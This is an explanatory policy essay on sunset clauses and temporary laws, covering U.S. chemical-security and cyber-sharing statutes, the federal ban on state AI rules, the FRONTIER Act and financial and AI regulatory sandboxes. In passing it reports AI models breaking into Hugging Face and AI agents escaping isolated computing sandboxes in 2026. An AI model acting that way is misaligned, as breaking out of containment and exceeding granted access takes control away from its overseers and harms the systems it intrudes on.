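| Ban on rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft (2004) | December 2012 | Extended it to 2015, then 2023, and then, after some short extensions, to January 2028 |

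In October 2006, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security the power to regulate chemical plants, to make it harder for terrorists to steal or release dangerous chemicals. The power was to last three years, to give Congress time to write a fuller law. The House passed one in 2009, but the Senate did not, and Congress kept extending the temporary version through spending bills. In 2014 it passed a fuller law, which was also temporary.

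The deadline was therefore meant more to produce a better statute than to measure the effects of the first one. Evaluators did study the programme, but the fairly basic question of how much it had reduced the plants' vulnerability was still open after more than a decade. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the department measure this reduction.

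In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years. Senate supporters tried to pass the extension by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. The Senate left for its summer recess without holding an ordinary vote. Officials could no longer inspect the roughly 3,200 high-risk plants, require companies to report dangerous chemicals, or check workers' names against the terrorist watchlist. Two years later Congress had still not restored these powers.

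The programme lapsed because one senator objected and the Senate failed to find time for a vote, not because anyone had shown that the threat was gone or that the programme had failed. It is also hard to tell what harm the lapse did, because terrorist attacks on American chemical plants are so rare that a year without one proves very little. The harm from letting a frontier AI rule expire would be hard to measure too.

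The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was better evaluated. It lets companies share signs of a cyberattack, such as the address of a malicious website, with the government and each other, and protects them from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), legislators worried at the time about what would happen to personal information that companies passed on. Such concerns led Congress to give the law an expiry date, according to Lawfare (2025).

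Inspectors general reviewed the law regularly, and the Congressional Research Service notes that recent reviews have not found any unlawful sharing of personal information. This was fairly reassuring for Congress on privacy, but the evidence on the law's usefulness was more mixed. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the basic requirements had been met but that there had been limited progress on the quality of the information (DHS OIG, 2022). A later review, reported by The Record, found that participants in the government's automated sharing system fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that sharing of threat indicators through it fell by 93%. Companies can also share information in other ways, so total sharing may have fallen much less.

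These findings had little to do with what followed. Paul, who by 2025 chaired the Senate committee responsible for the law, blocked any long renewal that lacked an amendment to stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that a long-term extension had support in both parties. The law lapsed twice, the first time when the government shut down. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), citing guidance from the federal cybersecurity agency, dates the lapses from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026.

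*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* explains this outcome well. The expiry date was supposed to make Congress examine the law. If the law expired, companies would lose their protection, which most senators strongly disliked. Paul, a committee chairman, apparently minded this less, which gave him leverage over a different subject.

The first lapse served as an accidental experiment. About a month into it, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency, said that sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). Michael Daniel, whose Cyber Threat Alliance helps companies share information, told Roll Call a year later that he hadn't seen much change, although the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining in. This is only weak evidence that the legal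 protection matters less than its supporters claim, because six weeks is short and companies may have expected Congress to fill the gap afterwards. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) explains that the renewal of February 2026 was indeed retroactive.

Daniel wants Congress to update the law's definitions to cover threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another model on its answers. GAO noted in November 2026 that the law predates generative AI, which makes AI-specific threats harder to report. After three extensions, the law still doesn't mention AI. The sunset was meant to give Congress a chance to revise the text, but short renewals have left it mostly unchanged.

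A defence bill that the House passed in July would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The bill was still under negotiation in early December. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that disagreements over the war with Iran were holding up both the defence bill and the next stopgap funding bill. The law was due to expire again on 11 December, and its renewal depended almost entirely on issues unrelated to cybersecurity.

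### Two temporary bans that kept going

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred state and local governments for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out online commerce. Congress wanted to protect a young industry while a new 19-member commission worked out how to tax it sensibly. The commission needed a two-thirds majority to make formal recommendations and couldn't reach one on the central questions, but Congress still renewed the ban.

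When Congress renewed the ban again in 2004, it asked GAO to study the ban's effects. GAO reported in 2006 that taxes on internet access had no statistically significant effect, at the 5% level, on whether households adopted broadband. This finding gave little support to a ban meant to help the internet grow, though it didn't prove that the taxes were harmless. Congress renewed the ban for seven years in 2007.

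In 2016 Congress made the ban on taxing internet access permanent as part of a much larger trade law. To get there, Senate leaders promised supporters of an online sales tax bill that the Senate would consider that bill later in the year. This bargain settled the matter more than seventeen years after Congress had passed a three-year ban. By then internet access was no longer a young industry, but customers were used to paying no tax on it, and very few politicians wanted to be responsible for a new tax.

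Commercial spaceflight has been through a similar process, but its ban is still temporary. In December 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the design or operation of private spacecraft to protect the people aboard. The FAA could still protect people on the ground, and companies had to tell passengers about the risks in writing. The industry called this a learning period, in which companies would try different designs and the FAA would find out which were dangerous before it wrote any rules.

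Between 2005 and the first deadline in December 2012, no company flew anyone to space under an FAA licence, so there was almost nothing to learn from. Congress had set the date by guessing how quickly the industry would grow, but regular passenger flights began only in 2021. A deadline tied to a certain number of flights would have worked much better.

The law has an exception for accidents. The FAA may restrict or prohibit a design feature or operating practice that has seriously injured or killed someone aboard, or that contributed to an unplanned event with a high risk of doing so. This resembles a trigger rule, but it permits the FAA to act without imposing a duty on anyone.

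On 31 October 2014 SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that Scaled Composites was testing for Virgin Galactic, broke up over California's Mojave Desert. The co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, died, and the pilot was badly hurt. Alsbury had unlocked the movable tail too early, while the craft was still speeding up, and aerodynamic forces swung the tail out of position. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Scaled Composites had failed to protect the craft against a single human error of this kind. It also criticised the FAA, which had waived some of its hazard-analysis requirements without checking that the company's other precautions were adequate.

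The accident clearly fell within the exception, because a design feature had contributed to a death. But the FAA did not respond with a new rule on spacecraft design, and Virgin Galactic added its own device to stop pilots from unlocking the tail too early. In November 2015, four months after the safety board finished its investigation, Congress extended the ban to 2023. People learned a good deal from the investigation, but it would have happened whether or not the ban had an expiry date.

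The 2015 extension required an outside assessment of whether the industry and the FAA were ready for safety rules. The research organisation RAND carried it out and in 2023 recommended letting the ban expire that October as planned. RAND pointed out that expiry would only let the FAA begin writing rules, with the industry's help, and that this would take years. RAND also thought the FAA would need more staff and money.

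Congress instead extended the ban to January 2028. Companies could reasonably argue that a common rule might suit some of them badly because they still had few flights and very different vehicles. But legislators had asked an independent evaluator a question, received the answer before the deadline and done the opposite. The ban has also continued past two of the points at which its original supporters might have expected it to end.

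### Choosing the terms of an expiry date

Evidence did not clearly decide the outcome in any of the four federal cases. That doesn't make expiry dates useless, because legislators designed several of these clauses badly. The state reviews worked better where officials had a timetable, fixed criteria and a permanent staff.

The length of the first term should depend on when useful evidence will exist. For a frontier AI law, three years is long enough to cover several generations of models but may produce only one or two rounds of official reports. California's first incident summary, for example, comes a year after SB 53's duties began. A 2026 House draft that would block some state AI laws also has a three-year sunset, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Legislators could instead tie expiry to an event, such as the second official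 report. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) sorts such clauses mainly by how much legal certainty they leave. That is the right concern, because companies could argue for months about whether "adequate testing methods" exist, while the publication of a report is easy to verify.

Independent evaluators seem necessary but far from sufficient. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy considers reviews central to making sunset clauses in emergency laws effective. Frazier suggests that university AI law centres could set objective criteria and publish assessments before each vote. The centres could be a useful source of evaluators, though some would probably depend on AI companies for funding. They wouldn't solve the problem in the spaceflight case, where Congress received a competent assessment and was free to ignore it. A statute could at least require the responsible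 committee to hold a public hearing on the evaluator's report and answer it in writing.

People also take some reviews much more seriously than others. Frazier notes that nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 of their regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of 22 agencies found that they revised, clarified or removed text in 90% of their completed reviews. Frazier infers that statutes may need correcting about as often. The 90% figure doesn't support that inference well, because it includes changes as small as rewording a confusing sentence, and agencies often choose which rules to review.

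Fixed criteria for renewal would make it harder to present a bargain as a judgement about results. None of the four federal laws specified what measured result would justify renewal. For an AI audit duty, legislators could say in advance that they will consider how often auditors found serious problems the developer had missed, and how the developer responded. The number of catastrophes would be a poor criterion, because a count of zero wouldn't show that the audits had worked. One legislature can't oblige the next to follow its criteria, so their main effect is to embarrass people who ignore them.

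The consequences of a missed vote probably matter most, since missed votes are so common. Colorado and Texas give an expiring agency about a year to wind up its affairs, which leaves time to correct an accident. Court orders have a similar effect in federal surveillance law. Section 702, which allows the collection of foreigners' communications, expired in June 2026, but existing orders allow collection to continue until March 2027 (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, 2026). This delay protects the programme from accidental closure but also reduces the pressure on Congress to decide.

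Legislators could set different defaults for different parts of a frontier AI law. A costly audit requirement might expire without a vote, while incident reporting continued to provide the evidence needed to decide whether to bring the audits back. Legislators could also guarantee a floor vote on renewal by a certain date. A guaranteed vote would have prevented Paul from ending the chemical programme alone, without requiring anyone to support the programme.

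### Companies that wait for the vote

An expiry date may discourage companies from preparing properly. Frazier accepts that a vague sunset can leave them unsure whether a rule will last and how much to change their operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) criticizes the cyber law's short renewals and lapses for making long-term planning difficult. Before 2014, the chemical industry made a similar complaint about yearly renewals, as companies were deciding whether to spend money on fences, cameras and other lasting improvements.

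How serious this is depends on the kind of cost. Suppose a developer must monitor its models for dangerous behaviour. It can build its own system for $6 million and run it for $1 million a year, or hire contractors for $3 million a year. The rule lasts two years, after which legislators will renew it for four more with probability *r*. If the rule expires, the system is worthless.

Building at once has an expected cost of 8 + 4*r* million dollars, where *r* is the chance that the rule is renewed. Hiring contractors for two years and building only if the rule is renewed has an expected cost of 6 + 10*r* million dollars. The company should therefore build at once only if it thinks the chance of renewal is above one in three. With a first term of one year, the threshold rises to two in three, and with a first term of three years, any chance of renewal is enough.

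So the objection is strong when terms are short and initial costs are large. Protecting model weights from theft is a good example, since it may require a company to redesign its data centres. A duty to send officials a report costs little to set up, and a company can stop reporting without having wasted much. If a company delays but contractors do the monitoring equally well, it loses some money and nobody is less safe. Delay harms the public when the temporary option is worse, or when companies postpone the work altogether and hope the rule will disappear.

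Legislators can reduce the problem by holding the renewal vote a year before the rule expires, or by giving the most expensive duties a longer first term. Independent audit requirements would need this more than most rules, because audit firms have to invest as well. A firm that spends two years training specialists in frontier models needs some confidence that developers will still have to hire auditors in the third year.

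## Proposals for a temporary federal ban on state AI rules

Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried to stop states from regulating AI by preempting their rules, which means displacing state law with federal law. Several proposals would have banned state rules for a fixed number of years. The expiry of such a ban would restore states' power to protect people, rather than ending a protection as the expiry of a safety rule does.

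### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a ban on laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with an exception for laws that made AI easier to adopt. Butler (2025) explains in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that Senator Ted Cruz's version would have taken federal funding away from states that enforced AI rules. Supporters shortened the ban to five years as a compromise, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

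The moratorium offered no federal safety rules in exchange. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who later co-wrote the main House bill on frontier AI, has called it a "messaging amendment". MeriTalk's *Obernolte* reports that he never expected it to get out of committee. He said the point was that the federal government should act first and define what states may regulate. But the moratorium defined very little, and it would have frozen most state AI law for a decade when ChatGPT was less than three years old.

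### One training run for fifty states

In *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (September 2025), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier makes a better argument for preemption. He starts from Justice Brandeis's condition that a state's experiment should not put the rest of the country at risk. Developers don't train a separate model for each state, because a training run costs millions or billions of dollars. Suppose California made developers remove certain biology papers from their training data. A company that wanted to keep its Californian customers would have to train its model without those papers, and a researcher in Texas would get the same model, even though Texans had no vote on the rule.

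Frazier contrasts this with a California law on how farmers house pigs, which the Supreme Court upheld in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. Farmers elsewhere could keep separate herds for California, but a developer can't divide a training run that way. He would therefore have the federal government control how companies build and distribute models, and have states regulate how people use them in places such as schools, hospitals and police departments.

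The argument is strong against a state rule that changes the model itself, but much weaker against the frontier laws that states have actually passed. Those laws mostly require companies to publish documents, report incidents and, in Illinois, hire auditors. A company can send one report to California and another to New York without changing the model it sells in Texas. The laws still have some effect outside the state, since a company can hardly follow its published precautions only in California, but this is a smaller burden than having to train the model differently.

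The dangers of AI also cross state lines, which is a good reason for a national safety standard but not for banning state rules with no national standard to replace them. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

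### A three-year ban with waivers

Frazier also argues that most state "experiments" aren't real experiments. He wants states to test a clear hypothesis, collect data and ideally replicate the results. He drafted a model bill, the UNITE-AI Act, to impose more discipline. It would ban state rules on AI development for three years but let a state apply to the Commerce Department for a waiver. The state would have to show a local need, collect data on the law's effects, and end the law within 18 months unless it got a new waiver.

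Officials would take comments on each application for a set period, such as 30 days, and then have 90 days to decide. A state that applied on the first day could begin its trial in month four, finish it in month 22, and run a second one for the remaining 14 months. If a state applied after month 14, its trial would end with the national ban, before reaching 18 months.

The conditions for a waiver are also hard to satisfy. A state needs a waiver only if its law regulates how companies develop or distribute models, yet officials may grant one only if the law has minimal effects outside the state. By Frazier's account of training, few such laws could meet that condition, although a reporting duty might. Officials would also have to reject a law that simply duplicated another state's efforts. That would prevent the replication Frazier wants, since New York couldn't adopt California's rule to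 test whether it worked equally well in New York.

The national ban would expire after three years unless Congress extended it, and a commission would first report on how it had worked. But the old state laws would not automatically take effect again. Frazier's draft isn't entirely clear on whether a new vote in a state legislature would be enough to restore them. Either way, if Congress let the ban expire, supporters of state rules would have to get them approved again.

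### The Great American AI Act draft

Congress did not adopt Frazier's proposal. In December 2025, House Republicans tried and failed to put a ban on state AI rules into the annual defence bill, according to Semafor's *Debatable*. President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order directed federal agencies to challenge "onerous" laws and to use federal grants as leverage. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order can't block states. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass broad preemption, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026).

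On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it combined preemption with federal safety duties. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire licensed outside verifiers. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) adds that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

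The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate deployment and use. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law on disclosing training data and "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft itself did not distinguish between "preempt" and "federalize".

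The line between development and use is also unclear. In the Future of Privacy Forum's example, a state could probably regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but a rule that required changes to the model's training might fall under the ban. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter in which 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted that technology companies would use the provision to challenge state laws in court.

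Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that states have led on privacy and online safety because Congress has not. Frontier AI supports his argument, since three states have passed safety laws and Congress has passed none. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly objected that the draft would turn the current floor under state AI laws into a federal ceiling. States could then no longer respond to new harms, and Congress could no longer observe the effects of stricter state rules.

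A ceiling would remove little variation at first, because the three state laws are so alike, but it would prevent additions like Illinois's audits. Fiefia's own bill in Utah would have made large developers publish child protection plans for some popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. It failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, so federal pressure can stop a state experiment even without a preemption law.

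Companies reply that differing state laws are expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would increase tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but few of them concerned catastrophic risk from frontier models. Most of the differences between states are therefore probably in laws about how people use AI, which the June draft would largely have left in place.

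*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters, and the consumer group Public Citizen and the union federation AFL-CIO among critics of its preemption clause. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft couldn't serve as a basis for productive discussion. Some industry groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

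### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft and introduced its frontier safety provisions as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
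| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework; a yearly outside audit; registration |
| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with reports at least every six months |

The tiers partly follow Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggestion to base duties on what a company spends. But a company has to pass both the spending test and the sales test, so a start-up with heavy spending and no sales would stay in the lowest tier, as it would under SB 53.

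The yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. The licensed verifier also judges whether the framework is good enough, which California's law doesn't require anyone to do. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which could be lenient because a company can always predict enormous benefits. If the verifier recommends changes, the company must respond in writing within 14 days. The bill sets fines for denying access or failing to respond. It sets no specific fine for leaving a weakness uncorrected, though later regulations could require a correction.

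The verifier's work also depends on a sunrise clause, under which the duty begins one year after the Commerce Department first licenses a verifier able to take on a client. An administration that disliked the duty could delay it by licensing no verifiers.

An official in the Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them. Raising them makes sense because a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. But if a model trained with a tenth of that compute turned out to be just as dangerous, Congress would have to vote again to bring it under the law.

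The bill defines incidents more usefully than SB 53 does. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was injured. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would probably count, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

### Emergency orders that expire

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce temporarily suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary judgement and would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately violated an order could go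 to prison for up to ten years.

One official can renew these orders without winning a vote, so they avoid the main weakness of the sunset clauses in Congress's own laws. But the first deadline is tight. If a company asks for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed, and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to rule, only five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. After a lapse, the Secretary cannot issue a final order, because that requires a provisional order already in force, and the bill forbids another provisional order on the same facts. The government would have to wait until the facts had materially changed.

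The short terms protect companies from an official who wants to punish them. So does a rule that no other federal official, including the president, may use any other means to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

### Preemption without an expiry date

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. Section 9 has no end date, and the bill has no general sunset clause.

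The July text drops the June draft's three-year limit, so the ban would last until Congress changed the law. The states would now need a vote in Congress to end the ban, whereas under the June draft companies would have needed one to keep it. People still refer to the old limit. At a panel in December, Fiefia criticised the frontier bill by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The July ban is narrower in return. Trahan's office says it covers the same areas as the federal bill. California's law on disclosing training data, for example, seems to survive because it isn't about catastrophic risk. The federal duties have no expiry date either, so Congress couldn't accidentally let them lapse while the ban remained in force.

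However, the ban protects any company that builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. If a company built a smaller model that was dangerous, federal law would require no safety disclosures, and a state couldn't require them either.

Section 9 sets no starting date, so the ban would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks. California's requirement could lapse in the meantime, although a court might read the word "new" as exempting duties that states had already imposed.

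On 19 November Trahan, a Democrat, released an outline that would change the clause to "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. The federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would replace California's 15-day deadline, but another state could require reports within 24 hours. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had argued for a federal floor a year earlier.

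Other comparisons would be harder. A state might require reports within 48 hours, but only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which would be stricter on timing but narrower in coverage. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective".

A federal floor would address Carson's objection but not Frazier's, because the strictest state could still set the rule for everyone. It would also let states test only whether stricter rules worked better, so no state could show that a lighter rule worked just as well.

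### If Congress does nothing

A three-year term can help either side, depending on what expires. The table covers a case in which Congress passes both federal safety duties and a ban on similar state rules, then can't agree on anything in year three.

| What expires | What happens in year four | Who needs to win a vote before then |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ban | Federal duties continue, and states can add their own | Companies that want a single national rule |
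| Only the federal duties | Developers have no duties in these areas, and states can't create any | People who want safety rules |
| Both | Federal duties end, and states can act again | It depends on whether old state laws revive |
| Neither | Everything continues | Anyone who wants a change |

The June draft seems to have been of the third kind. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's transparency and audit duties would expire after three years, along with the ban. The FRONTIER Act is of the fourth kind.

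Whether old state laws revive when a federal law expires can affect who wants to renew it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety group values the federal duties at 10, the old state laws at 7 and no rules at 0. Developers expect costs of 4 under the federal duties, 6 under the state laws and 0 with no rules. If the state laws would revive, both sides prefer to renew the federal law, because the safety group gains 3 and developers save 2. If expiry would instead leave no rules, developers prefer to let the federal law lapse, because they save 4.

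If the old state laws do not come back into force, as in Frazier's model bill, developers save 4 by letting the federal law expire, at least until the states legislate again. The safety group then loses all 10, so it would accept a much weaker federal law to prevent the expiry. A one-sentence clause on whether state laws revive could therefore determine which side has the advantage in the renewal talks.

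The effects of a temporary law also depend on when the worst risks from frontier AI arrive. If they arrive within three years, a three-year safety duty provides most of the benefit of a permanent one, and a three-year ban on state rules does most of the harm of a permanent one. If they arrive later, a temporary ban may do little damage, and a temporary duty may end just before people need it.

States shouldn't assume that a temporary ban would end on time, since Congress repeatedly extended earlier ones on internet taxes and spaceflight rules. A few large companies would benefit greatly from an extension and could afford to lobby for it.

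### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither bill has become law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that in July the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the June draft's other provisions, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that House leaders sent the frontier bill mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November and a full House vote on a combined package in December. At the end of November, Trahan still hadn't released the full text of her floor version.

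Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most major bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will still need some Republican votes, and President Trump can veto whatever passes.

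Congress has not acted, so states are free to legislate for now. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think that states may move faster than Congress. Fiefia, who has won a seat in Utah's state senate, plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

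## Regulatory sandboxes in finance and in AI

Frazier's model bill would let a state try out a rule for 18 months. A regulatory sandbox similarly lets a company temporarily test a product on real customers while a regulator watches. Software engineers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computer environment, the kind that AI agents broke out of in 2026. Regulatory sandboxes began in British finance, and the EU and some American states have since adopted them for AI.

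### How the British scheme works

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox to applicants in June 2016. The FCA's founding document, *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), proposed it because start-ups needed authorisation to offer most financial services, and so could spend a lot on legal compliance before finding out whether anyone wanted their product.

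A firm applies with a test plan. It must show that its product is new, is likely to benefit consumers and needs a supervised trial. It must also be ready to begin the test. The FCA says that firms that are ready have generally built a version of the product and raised the money for the test.

If the FCA accepts the plan, a case officer helps the firm choose from several legal tools. The FCA's most common tool in the first year was a restricted authorisation, a licence to serve only the number or type of customers in the plan. The FCA can also explain how a rule applies to the test, waive one of its own rules, or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action. But it can't waive national or international law, and the letter doesn't limit what the firm owes its customers, according to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page.

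The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes two tests that show how the safeguards work. In one, a firm promised people who were moving house that it would sell their home within 90 days or lend them 95% of its market value without interest. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital in case too many homes failed to sell and it could not fund the loans. Demand was higher than the firm expected, and it changed its prices in response to customers' comments. Another firm tested automated financial advice. Its customers received the advice immediately but had to wait for a human adviser to check it before acting on it.

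A test usually lasts up to six months, and the FCA monitors it throughout. Every firm needs an exit plan so that it can stop at any point with minimal harm to customers. One firm used its plan in the first year because too few customers had signed up. After the test, each firm writes a report and decides whether to ask the FCA to lift the restrictions. Deloitte's *FCA’s regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018) found that participants broadly liked the scheme but wanted more clarity about this last stage.

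The regulator is also supposed to learn from a sandbox. During the first tests, the FCA saw banks refuse accounts to what looked like whole categories of firm, especially those that used digital currencies or the shared ledgers behind them. Some firms couldn't run their tests as planned. The FCA said it would use such insights in supervision and policymaking, but it didn't name any rule it had changed because of them.

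### What the funding studies measure

The FCA judged the first year of its sandbox a success. Three-quarters of the first group of firms completed their tests, and about 90% of those continued towards a wider launch. These figures have no comparison group, and the FCA had chosen the firms partly because they seemed ready to succeed.

The regulator's choice of which firms to admit creates selection bias. Suppose 100 firms apply. Whether or not they are admitted, 40 strong firms will each raise £1 million and 60 weak ones will each raise £200,000. If the regulator admits 20 strong firms and 5 weak ones, the admitted firms will raise an average of £840,000 and the rejected ones about £413,000, even though the sandbox has no effect.

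Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, dealt with this problem fairly well. They studied 56 start-ups that entered the British sandbox in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. They compared each firm's funding before and after entry with the funding of firms that would enter later. The FCA eventually accepted every firm in the study, so the comparison doesn't depend on differences between accepted and rejected firms.

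Firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital over the next two years, or roughly $700,000 by Cornelli and colleagues' calculation. The probability that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by about three percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. Cornelli and colleagues found almost the same effect when they matched 54 of the sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered.

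The 15% is approximate. Most firms raise nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so Cornelli and colleagues added one to every amount before taking logs. With so many zeros, the estimated percentage depends partly on whether amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. Other statistical methods also gave a positive effect, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

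The timing of applications could also make the sandbox's effect on funding look larger than it is. A firm might apply just when it is about to expand and look for investors, and the FCA's readiness test makes this more likely. Funding showed no unusual growth in the quarters before entry, which is reassuring, but firms' private plans don't appear in the data.

The effect was strongest for small, young firms, and sandbox firms attracted more first-time and foreign investors. Firms whose chief executive knew financial law benefited less. Cornelli and colleagues infer that the sandbox reassured investors and reduced legal costs. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

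But a firm can attract investors and survive for years while overcharging its customers. The 2020 study says it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability. It also doesn't test whether the FCA wrote better rules, which would require a list of rules that changed after sandbox tests and evidence that the new versions worked better. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) finds little empirical research on what sandboxes achieve and notes that policymakers report mixed results on whether they increase competition.

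The funding result is also slightly worrying, because investors may treat admission to a sandbox as official approval. A sandbox could then help firms raise money even when the regulator learns nothing from the test.

### AI sandboxes compared

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or take part in a joint one. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but few countries were close to meeting it. In August 2025, Ahern counted only one working sandbox, in Spain, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Five countries were building theirs, and four more had said they intended to.

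The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline for countries to open a sandbox to 2 August 2027, four months before the duties for high-risk uses begin (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). If a country opens its sandbox on that date and the first test takes six months, companies will get the results two months after those duties begin.

The Omnibus also lets the AI Office run an EU-wide sandbox. Small companies and start-ups will have priority, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The European Commission had proposed starting the sandbox in 2028.

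Researchers disagree about whether the EU's sandboxes can relax the rules. Ahern says they can't, and that completing a test creates no presumption that a company's system complies. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues say in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that authorities may temporarily exempt a company from duties such as record-keeping. The text of the Act seems closer to Ahern's view. Article 57 protects a company from fines if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but the company remains liable for damage to others. However, Article 59 relaxes one restriction by letting developers of certain public-interest systems reuse personal data collected for another purpose.

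This may not be enough to attract companies. A developer would have to show an unfinished product to officials who may later supervise it, while a competitor could follow the EU's technical standards, once they exist, and be presumed compliant without a test.

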